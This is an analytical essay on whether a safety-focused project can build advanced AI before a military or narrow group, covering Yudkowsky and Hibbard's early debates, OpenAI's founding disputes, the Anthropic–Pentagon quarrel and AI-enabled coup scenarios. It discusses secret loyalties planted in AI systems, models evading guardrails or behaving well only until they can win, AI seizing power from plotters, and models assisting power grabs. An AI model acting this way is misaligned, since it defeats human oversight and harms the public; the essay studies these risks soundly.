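# Can a safety-focused project build advanced AI before a military or a narrow interest does?

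## The plan to build safe AI before anyone else

Under the build-first plan, careful, public-spirited people would try to avoid a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence by building it before an army, a ruling faction or a company serving only its owners does. The plan took shape around 2000, when a small circle of programmers and futurists, who corresponded mostly by mailing list, began to argue about who would build a machine smarter than its makers and what it would do. Supporters of the plan and most of its critics agree that such machines are possible and dangerous, but disagree about the remedy.

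Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, unlike a program that can only play chess or read medical scans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at that work, including science and strategy. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the term also covers the few organisations that build them. A developer's lead is the number of months the next developer would need to catch up.

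An intelligence explosion, or hard takeoff, is a rapid rise in capability that would follow if AI systems improved AI systems faster than people can. Older texts often call it "the Singularity". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) recounts I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. An explosion matters to the build-first plan because it could turn a small lead into a huge one. A project three months ahead when its system starts to improve itself might be out of reach by the time a rival gets to the same point, whereas without an explosion the rival would be only three months behind.

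### Where the plan came from

By early 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who was then nineteen, was arguing for building advanced AI quickly because he feared molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, and above all a war fought with it. In March 1999 den Otter (1999), a fellow member of the Extropians mailing list, quoted Yudkowsky's estimates back to him. Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015, perhaps as early as 2003, and thought a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020, or in 2006 with luck. Den Otter thought a rational person should delay superhuman AI at almost any cost. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that delay greatly raised the chance of "a killing war", and that everyone would do better if superhuman AI were created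 as fast as possible, almost whatever the odds that it would be hostile.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated that at the current pace nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, which he considered ten years too late. He thought AI would be easier to speed up than nanotechnology, and set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, firms would improve it for profit, and a nonprofit institute would pay for the last stage. He estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, with $300,000 in hand to survive three years. He expected "many powerful organizations" to develop military uses of nanotechnology at full speed, shut others out, and use their advantage for blackmail or attack. He saw AI as the way to escape that race, and wrote that with the world on course for destruction,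 nobody could be picky about what kind of superintelligence came first.

Within months, on 27 July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose for tax was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The plan soon no longer included the volunteers and the new industry. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list in January 2001 that he had figured out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. By then, the Institute's website had given a best guess that, depending on funding, its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. All those dates passed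 without the war or the AI.

In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) introduced "Friendly" as a technical term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and by whatever those systems might grow into. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail as the AI grew. He expected safety work to take less than a tenth of the programmers' hours, so a careless rival would gain little speed by skipping it. He also held that a ban could not work, because computing power would keep growing and bring AI within reach of non-compliant nations, then factions, then a lone hacker. In his view, outlawing the research would only give the lead to people who cared less about safety.

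Yudkowsky at first adopted Friendliness as a goal without slowing his plans. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a later essay on his mistakes, he recalls that he had wanted any superintelligence, by any method, as soon as possible, and that in 2001 he still meant to start coding as soon as the money came in. He changed his mind late in 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at his 1997 designs and seeing that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. Being the best available project would have been no protection, because the danger did not depend on how competitors were doing. He resolved not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

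That resolution put developing a theory of safety before building the AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on the essay that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that insisted on this order was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the outcome is good. Both remarks seem right, and a defender of the plan has to address both.

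The Institute gradually stopped presenting itself as the builder. By 2011 the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* described its mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without specifying who would create it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but that whoever did it would need, from the ground up, a level of concern far beyond anything he saw in existing AI projects. By 2023 he no longer supported his own plan and was campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development. The plan's present-day adherents are frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, that give safety as their reason for building.

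### What the words cover

"First" is hard to define because AI systems gain different capabilities at different times. A system may outdo people at programming in one year and at planning a military campaign some years later. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, defined the finish as a threshold, for instance the point where self-improvement begins to sustain itself. If everything afterwards depends on the character of whichever mind crosses that threshold, an earlier lead matters only as far as it helps a developer reach it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe spoke in a talk of superhuman AI "in strategically relevant domains" (Dafoe, 2017). On that view there are several thresholds, and one developer might be first in cyberattack and third in weapons design.

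In 2008, a central issue between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky was whether a single sharp threshold exists. They discussed an imaginary firm, UberTool, that claims to be about to burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answered that it would take an advance on the scale of the invention of brains.

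The most useful definition of being first is reaching AGI before any military or narrow group does. A project's lead is then the time until one of them reaches it too. Coming second to another safety-focused project does not hurt the plan. The definition should not include gaining the power to stop other projects, because that would make the claim "being first lets it stop the others" true by definition and therefore uninformative.

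A safety-focused project is an organisation that builds advanced AI, or intends to, and whose declared main purpose is for such AI to be safe and benefit everyone. The Singularity Institute of 2000 qualifies. A charity that only studies safety does not, because it builds nothing, and neither does an army laboratory with an excellent testing office, because its care serves the army's ends. A company with shareholders can qualify if safety and general benefit really are its declared main purpose. However, its owners also want a return, and where that return conflicts with the good of people at large, it is a narrow interest, meaning the interest of a small group against that of everyone else. The same company can therefore pursue the plan's aim in one decision and a narrow interest in another. The definition relies on declared purpose because, if only organisations that in fact stayed careful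 counted as safety-focused, it would settle in advance whether such projects can stay careful in a race.

A military builder here means one that decides what a system learns to do and holds its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. An army that rents a private company's model does neither. It is a customer, and the supplier may forbid certain uses or end the contract. In 2001 Yudkowsky even imagined a Friendly AI that would itself refuse to develop weapons, though it would gladly work on defences against nanotechnology. An army becomes a builder, though a derivative one, if it takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, and retrains it to choose targets. A state that seizes a laboratory also becomes a builder, even if it has trained nothing. An army that only rents a model can still do harm with it, which is why the argument below begins with who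 *gets* advanced AI. Building advanced AI first does not keep it from an army if the safety-focused project is the one selling it to them.

"Prevent" can mean at least three things here. A project could forestall a rival by arriving early enough that the rival has no reason, or no chance, to go ahead. It could deter the rival, leaving it able to build but afraid of the response. Or it could disarm the rival by disabling or removing what it already has. These require very different amounts of power, and the early texts assume a great deal of it. In 2000 Yudkowsky aimed to create at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. In 2001 he thought the likely result was a "Sysop", a single AI that would act as the operating system of the solar system and remain unobtrusive until somebody tried to use matter under their control to harm another person.

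His reason was that winning the race once might do little to prevent a dangerous AI from appearing later. If each new AI that passes the human level takes charge of its own territory, several good ones may come in a row, but an aggressor will eventually appear. A more modest version of the plan would aim only to hold rivals off until defences or a treaty were ready. It needs far less power, but its success depends much more on how other people use that time.

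### The argument in six premises

In a message of 13 January 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Paradox*, put humanity's chance of survival as a product:

P(survival) = P(AI comes before nanotechnology) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to create AI makes it Friendly)

The build-first plan becomes an argument with six premises if we replace nanotechnology with armies and narrow groups and break down what the first group to build AI has to accomplish.

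1. A military or narrow group that gets advanced AI first will do great harm.
2. Such a group will build it unless forestalled.
3. A safety-focused project can get there sooner.
4. It can do so without giving up its caution.
5. It can keep control of what it builds.
6. Being first lets it stop the others.

If all six hold, a safety-focused project that builds advanced AI first can prevent the harm, and the case for attempting one is strong.

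Premises 1 and 2 establish the need for the plan, and the other four concern whether it would work. If either of the first two is false, the plan may be feasible but pointless, or at least lose this reason for running its risks. Premise 5 could fail in two ways. The project could lose control to the machine, which may not do what its makers intended, or to other people, such as a government, an investor or a thief who takes the machine away. Premises 3, 4 and 6 all draw on the same lead. Each month of testing shortens it, and the project has only the remaining time to stop anyone else.

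Because every step has to succeed, moderate doubts add up quickly. Give each of the last four premises a nine in ten chance, assuming the ones before it hold, and the plan works about 66 times in 100; at eight in ten the figure is 41, and at seven in ten it is 24. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.)

A low chance of success is not enough to reject the plan, because its defenders compare it with the alternatives. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of a choice between two policies. One has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of running a 90 per cent risk of extinction, while the other certainly runs a 20 per cent risk. People may prefer the first because it feels safer, although its total risk of extinction is about 86 per cent. The comparison also has to include how the plan can fail. A project that loses the race has wasted its effort and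 may have taught its rivals something. If it wins and then loses control, it has either caused the disaster itself or delivered the machine to the group it set out to beat.

The main alternative to this plan is an organised popular movement strong enough to make governments legally require every AI builder to serve the interests of all. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard urged this approach on the Institute in 2003 (Hibbard, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*).

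## What is feared from a military or a narrow group

An army or a small group that built advanced AI first could do great harm in two ways. It could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it could fail to make the AI do what it intended and accidentally cause a disaster. Either danger would make the first premise of the build-first plan true, but the case for the plan is very different for each. If domination is the main danger, the builder's aims determine the outcome, and a public-spirited builder is a great improvement on a selfish one. If accident is the main danger, aims matter little, because a kind builder who cannot control the AI is as dangerous as a cruel one. An army is then worse than a charity only if it knows less or takes less care.

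### Who sets an AI's values

In a critique of the Singularity Institute sent to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003, Hibbard expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs, and thought many of them would want their AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would still get their ideas, because researchers would publish them, sell them or develop them for hire. He thought the most powerful systems would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on a researcher's desktop, and that their owners would choose the AI's values. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He most feared systems that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He concluded that only a public movement could make such owners protect everybody's interests.

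Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He thought an AI worth having would have to understand moral improvement, as people do, so that it could outgrow the morality of its makers' time, and that building one would be very hard. He argued that anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it a fair set that represented all of humanity, and he could hardly believe that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. He expected people without that skill to fail to give the AI even selfish goals, because it "would not hear what they thought they had said". Large computers also worried him, but only because they might let people build AI by brute force without understanding it.

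The argument is weak where it infers generosity from skill. Someone can know how to write fair values into a machine without wanting to do it, and the people who understand the machine may not be the ones who give the orders. Hibbard worried that researchers would sell their work. Yudkowsky replied that the Institute was a nonprofit, that he was not for sale at any price, and that he controlled only his own choices. His answer is honest, but it does not resolve Hibbard's worry about everyone else.

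Yudkowsky's argument about accident was much stronger, and he made it most vividly against Hibbard's design. Hibbard wanted an AI to learn what makes people happy from their faces, voices and body language. On 29 May Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug would satisfy this goal, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that the system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard thought an intelligent machine would come to link happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love of its mother. Yudkowsky later returned to the case in *Magical Categories*, where he quoted Hibbard's complaint that a superintelligence would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley face for a human one. But the objection holds even if the machine never makes that mistake. Despite Hibbard's good intentions, training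 could lead the machine to pursue mannequins even though it could tell them from people.

Hibbard argued that the Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, which left a loophole for any owner who wanted to define them to suit himself. Leaving an AI's values open may prevent one kind of accident but make domination easier.

### Six assumptions after two decades

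Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May and denied holding several of them.

1. *AI systems are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.* Hibbard objected to "short-term", since he thought foreseeing long-term effects was a key part of intelligence. Companies now sell AI largely as a tool, and it mostly behaves like one. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists models that got round their programmers' guardrails among the reasons why the US government became more careful. Ordinary tools do not do that.

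2. *An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI.* Hibbard thought efficient algorithms mattered too, but that nobody could keep the essential ones secret from powerful organisations. This has held up well. When Anthropic and the US government restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model highly skilled at finding flaws in software, experts soon saw that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long, as Klare reports.

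3. *There is no AI that rapidly improves itself, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, because everyone's systems improve at roughly the same rate.* "Where did this come from?" Hibbard asked. Yet on 26 May he wrote that he expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. So far several developers have advanced close together and none has left the rest behind. An explosion could still come, so this assumption remains undecided.

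4. *Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions.* Hibbard said he had never called safe AI easy, and Yudkowsky was right that it is not. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to their intentions. On the other hand, developers with no finished theory of morality have built systems that usually do what people ask. Yudkowsky's argument of 2003 left little room for this sort of half-control.

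5. *Government workers can look at an AI design and tell whether it is safe.* Hibbard compared AI to nuclear power, which officials do regulate, and later added that designers would have to satisfy the regulators. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's values off its parameters. Officials can test its behaviour, and an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. Such tests would miss a system that behaves well only until it can win.

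6. *Some settings of an AI matter greatly to society, officials can understand them, and the conflict of interest over them matters more than the builders' greater competence.* Otherwise, Yudkowsky wrote, there was nothing worth voting on. Hibbard answered that an AI built to maximise profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill many people. Settings of this kind clearly exist now. Whether a model may direct autonomous weapons is one of them. Whether they matter more than competence depends on how likely an accident is.

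Hibbard was the better judge of institutions and Yudkowsky of the technical difficulty. Their conclusions differed because they expected builders to have different amounts of control. Let *c* be the chance that a builder can control its AI, and *s* the chance that a builder in control uses it against everyone else. The chance of disaster is then

(1 − *c*) + *cs*,

where the first term is accident and the second is domination. Suppose *s* is 50 per cent for an army and 10 per cent for a charity. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of control, the army brings disaster 95 times in 100 and the charity 91 times, so it hardly matters which of them wins. With a 90 per cent chance of control, the figures are 55 and 19. (The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.)

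So if few projects can control the AI they build, beating an army to advanced AI helps only if the safety-focused project can control its AI much better than the army could. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) read the Institute as holding that designers with good and evil intentions were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI, and inferred that its only path to safety was to finish first. The accident argument can support that plan only with evidence that the Institute, or whoever takes its place, knows how to control what it builds.

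### Political and technical risk

Hibbard had another public exchange with the Institute between April and July 2012, this time with its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) returns to the earlier division, between the "technical" risk that AI escapes all human control and the "political" risk that it lets a small group dominate everyone else. Hibbard worried less about an AI that could not learn human values than about one that knew its powerful masters' values exactly and served them. He thought many AI experts dismissed the danger because they had considered only the technical risk, which they did not take seriously.

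Muehlhauser replied that a machine could learn human values without being motivated to follow them. He argued that billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and that getting the first superintelligence to pursue human values was like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard answered that every reasonable person ranks extinction near the bottom of possible outcomes, so an AI that combined people's values in any adequate way would avoid it. Muehlhauser doubted that people agree even on this, since some philosophers hold that it is better never to exist. He also asked who would count as human, and pointed out that a machine could avoid extinction by keeping everyone alive in a zoo.

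Neither persuaded the other. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and thought the disagreement came from their different intuitions. He also pointed out that an AI's designers have to combine different people's values only if the AI serves more than one person. The designers of a dictator's AI could therefore skip one of the hard technical problems in building a Friendly AI. They would still have to make the AI understand and obey the dictator, which may be most of the work, but their task is, if anything, slightly easier than building an AI to serve the public.

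Muehlhauser was "very worried" about AI designed to serve a narrow group, and just as worried about altruists who did not take unintended consequences seriously. This was a considerable change from 2003, when Yudkowsky thought it extremely implausible that anyone seeking to rule through AI could build it.

### An AI for one per cent of people

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how bad domination would be. One worried more about a "1% machine", an AI serving the most powerful hundredth of humanity, than about an accident that destroys civilisation, because the machine seemed much more likely. Another thought such a machine unlikely, because people would more readily fund and join a fair project than one run for an exclusive club. This commenter also thought it tolerable, because even a selfish club cares a little about outsiders. If the club's AI spent 0.001 per cent of its resources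 on what the rest of humanity wanted, the result would be worse than a Friendly AI only by a factor of 10⁵, which the commenter called negligible compared with the gap between a Friendly AI and an unfriendly one.

A third reader answered the point about recruitment by suggesting that "company" be substituted for "AI project". Companies find money and staff all the time while serving their owners, and the next reply conceded the point. Nobody in the thread questioned the arithmetic, which is less reassuring than it looks. If a Friendly AI's future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and value rises in proportion to resources, then the club's future is worth 0.00001 to everybody outside the club, who would lose nearly as much as they would from extinction. The argument works only if value levels off as resources grow. That is plausible for the needs of people alive today, because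 a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is still a million stars. It is less plausible for someone who thinks each additional happy life counts as much as the last. The argument also assumes that the club would give outsiders something and would not set out to harm them.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a deliberately rough research note, tentatively argues that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person. Training rewards current models for being patient, honest and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded human selfishness. But the comparison has to be between the AIs and people who would actually seize power. An AI that takes over is one whose training has failed badly. A person who takes over is more likely than most to be callous or vengeful, and may hurt people for the sake of it, which an AI with strange goals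 would have no reason to do.

The argument's main weakness, which Forethought acknowledges, is that it extrapolates from today's chatbots to future systems. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and an AI with the resulting drives could fill the future with activity of no value to anyone. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had previously considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. A model's good behavior under its makers' supervision is weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled the world. Still, nobody has shown that human domination would be mild enough for a builder to safely ignore in order to avoid an accident.

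### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, is the most detailed modern account of domination. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to produce things, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work, so a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

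A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. A few people inside an AI company might keep the best systems for planning, weapons design and cyberattack to themselves. Somebody might also build in a secret loyalty, so that AI systems appeared to put the law first while working for a small group. A whole AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems, so one act of tampering could spread very far. Officials or foreign adversaries might do this, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the report as saying that the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially where loyal AI systems have replaced their employees.

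AI systems could perhaps refuse to help with a power grab when people no longer would. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power has always needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models currently behave by sending requests for help with shifting power to 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user would take it from someone else. Within this second group, they refused 41.3 per cent of requests when the victim was a whole society and 13.8 per cent when it was a single person.

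So the models are less willing to help with a grab for power over a society than with an office intrigue, but they still give at least some help with most such grabs. A real plot might well meet more refusals, because the requests named no illegal means, Martorell and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning, and giving advice is far from taking part in a coup. But average refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent for the most compliant model to 35 per cent for the least, and a plotter could choose the most compliant. Refusals also do little to stop a model's builder, who can train them away, so they restrain an army that rents a model far more than one that holds the model's parameters.

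None of this makes a coup inevitable once power is concentrated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers one possible reason, which is that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth itself speeds up. For example, an economy might double in the first year, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third. A group one year ahead would at first be twice as rich as the next group, then four times and then eight times as rich, even though both follow the same growth path.

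*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into coups to argue that AI makes a state more capable but also makes its rulers dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander could seize power. They could divide control of AI systems for the same reason, but this helps only if no coalition can block every route to recovery.

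Domination and accident can also occur together. On LessWrong, a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with real power, with few people left to supervise it. If the AI's goals differed from what the plotter expected, it could keep that power for itself, and the plotter would be among the victims.

### An army under law and a company under its founders

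The fear of a military building advanced AI first is harder to justify when the military belongs to a democracy, because it answers to elected leaders, legislators and courts. A private AI company may promise to benefit everybody but answer in practice to its founders.

The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gave critics of armies much to cite. In it, the department described military AI as a race and told its commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment usually means the match between what a system does and what people want it to do. If the term has that meaning here, the department accepted a greater risk of accident in return for speed. It also set up a monthly board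 with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute, and ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

Five months later, Klare reports, a presidential memorandum required rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies and banned its use for unlawful surveillance of citizens. A government can evidently correct its course, but this correction came from the same administration that had ordered the haste, not from a court or a legislature. A later president could reverse it just as easily.

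The company in this example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. The democratic argument for his position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's founders. But legislators wrote most of the relevant law before anyone could automate an army or a police force, so "lawful" uses may include many that they never considered. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power.

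On this evidence, the company asked for more care than the army did. But the army is under more outside control, as long as that control depends on people who can refuse an order. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about every military. It holds best for a ruling faction that no court or electorate can stop, and it becomes true of a law-bound army as AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused.

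### When the careful project is the narrow group

The same test applies to safety-focused projects, and the early history of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shows how soon the problem can arise. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). They founded OpenAI with others that year. By 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, feared that Musk would end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

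The fuller text of Sutskever and Brockman's email in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes a reminder that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and for the same reason thought it unwise to adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Within about two years of setting out to keep AGI out of one person's control, the founders were arguing over whether one of them was about to gain that control. OpenAI says that Musk left when he did not get majority equity and full control. It published that account while fighting him in court, so the email, written before there was any lawsuit, is better evidence.

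Anthropic has tried to guard against this when training its models. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith count a seizure of power by Anthropic or its employees among the worst catastrophes, and tell Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate one even if Anthropic asks. That is a stronger commitment than a mission statement because it is meant to change what Claude does. But Anthropic trains Claude and can rewrite the constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve changes. A writer in Lawfare asks where a company would get the authority to issue a constitution.

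In 2003 Hibbard had made a harsher charge, that the Institute's circle despised the democratic process because it despised the public. He cited a message in which Samantha Atkins, a contributor to the mailing list, complained that most Americans believed in demons and could barely do simple algebra. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thought that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always bring misery once they gain power.

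"Always" is too strong, because a person can doubt that voters understand AI without wanting to exploit them. Yudkowsky's remedy was a fair method that would represent the whole species, which he believed would leave people nothing to fight over. People outside the project would still need a way to check that it had used such a method, and the power to stop it if it had not.

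## Whether militaries will develop advanced AI in any case

The second premise of the build-first plan is that a military or another narrow group will build advanced AI unless a safety-focused project builds it first. This premise needs little testing for companies that serve their owners, since several are already at the frontier. It is less clear for militaries, partly because people conflate three claims: that militaries will use advanced AI, that they will pay others to build it, and that they will build it themselves. Only the third would make a military a competitor in the race to build it.

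### Using, buying and building

Militaries already use AI on a large scale. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon has about three million civilian and military personnel.

Militaries also pay companies for AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use AI in national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google's Gemini was on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal first, and xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

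A military that buys AI comes closer to building it when it decides how the model behaves. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of general frontier models tuned for military use. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A customer who can specify how often a model refuses has some say over what it learns. But if the company keeps the trained parameters, it can still change the model or withdraw it.

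The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed how much the US military depends on private firms for AI. The government blacklisted the company in February 2026, although its models had been the first on classified military networks. Officials planned to move all classified work to other models by October. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They trace this dependence to decades of the military outsourcing more and more of its weapons and technology work.

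The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gave it a reason to want its own frontier model, since a military able to train one would hardly have been in this position. So far, however, it has responded by signing deals with other companies on terms that appear to give it more control. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon delay and trouble but did not keep it from getting frontier AI, because competitors were willing to sell.

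### Why an army might have to build

One argument that militaries will develop advanced AI in any case is that the advantage would be so large. A state whose AI far exceeded people at strategy, science and weapons design might defeat any rival, and might even shut down the rival's AI work. No state could trust another to forgo such an advantage. A treaty would not help if either side could cheat in secret, and software is easy to hide. The economist James Miller imagined an American president telling the generals that the CIA would probably fail to penetrate a Chinese AI project because it consisted of only twenty software engineers. Each state would therefore build advanced AI, even if both understood that haste could destroy them.

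Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, wrote in 2013 that governments had a fair chance of being the first to build AGI, even if they did not do the early work. He thought that unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not let private research continue indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate the project from Google or Goldman Sachs at some point, if the military was not already ahead in secret. He also hesitated to publicise the idea of an arms race because governments might take it seriously and start one sooner.

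Readers objected that governments might overlook AI until it was too late. That is harder to believe now that the Pentagon has renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that only the name changed, not the mission. But officials can take AI seriously in general and still fail to recognise which company's next model will matter.

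Others doubted that governments could build advanced AI, given their record with software and the salaries and freedom that technology companies offer. This objection has some force but is too sweeping, since the Pentagon's research agency paid for the network that became the internet, and American codebreakers were long ahead of everyone else in cryptography. Tomasik's version also partly avoids the problem, because a state that confiscates a finished model does not have to invent it. It would still need people to run and improve the model, and some of them might resign. Confiscation is worse for the build-first plan than competition, since a safety-focused project that got ahead would be the obvious one to seize.

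The claim that no state can afford to hold back depends on how dangerous the state believes AI to be. Suppose it values being the only country with advanced AI at 1, counts a loss of control over that AI as −9, and counts the present situation as 0. If its rival is holding back, building is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*,

where *p* is the chance of losing control. This is positive only if *p* is below 10 per cent. At a higher risk, a state that knows its rival is holding back does better to hold back too. If it believes the rival is building, it may still prefer to build, since staying out would expose it to the rival's mistakes and also to the rival's power. Two such states could both race or both wait, depending on what each believes about the other. (The values are invented, and a general who thinks the risk is tiny will want to build whatever the rival does.)

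Secrecy is also less of an obstacle to trust than it was in Miller's example. Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres, which are visible in satellite images, although these cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Secrecy can also hide restraint, since a state that has quietly decided not to build advanced AI may look much like one that is building it in secret.

When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent its development, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. Rivalry explains why a state would encourage AI research, but not why its army would do the research itself while the country's own companies are in the lead.

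### What Washington has ordered

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. Despite the name, the commission wanted the government mainly to fund AGI through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than build it itself. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both the proposal and the remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

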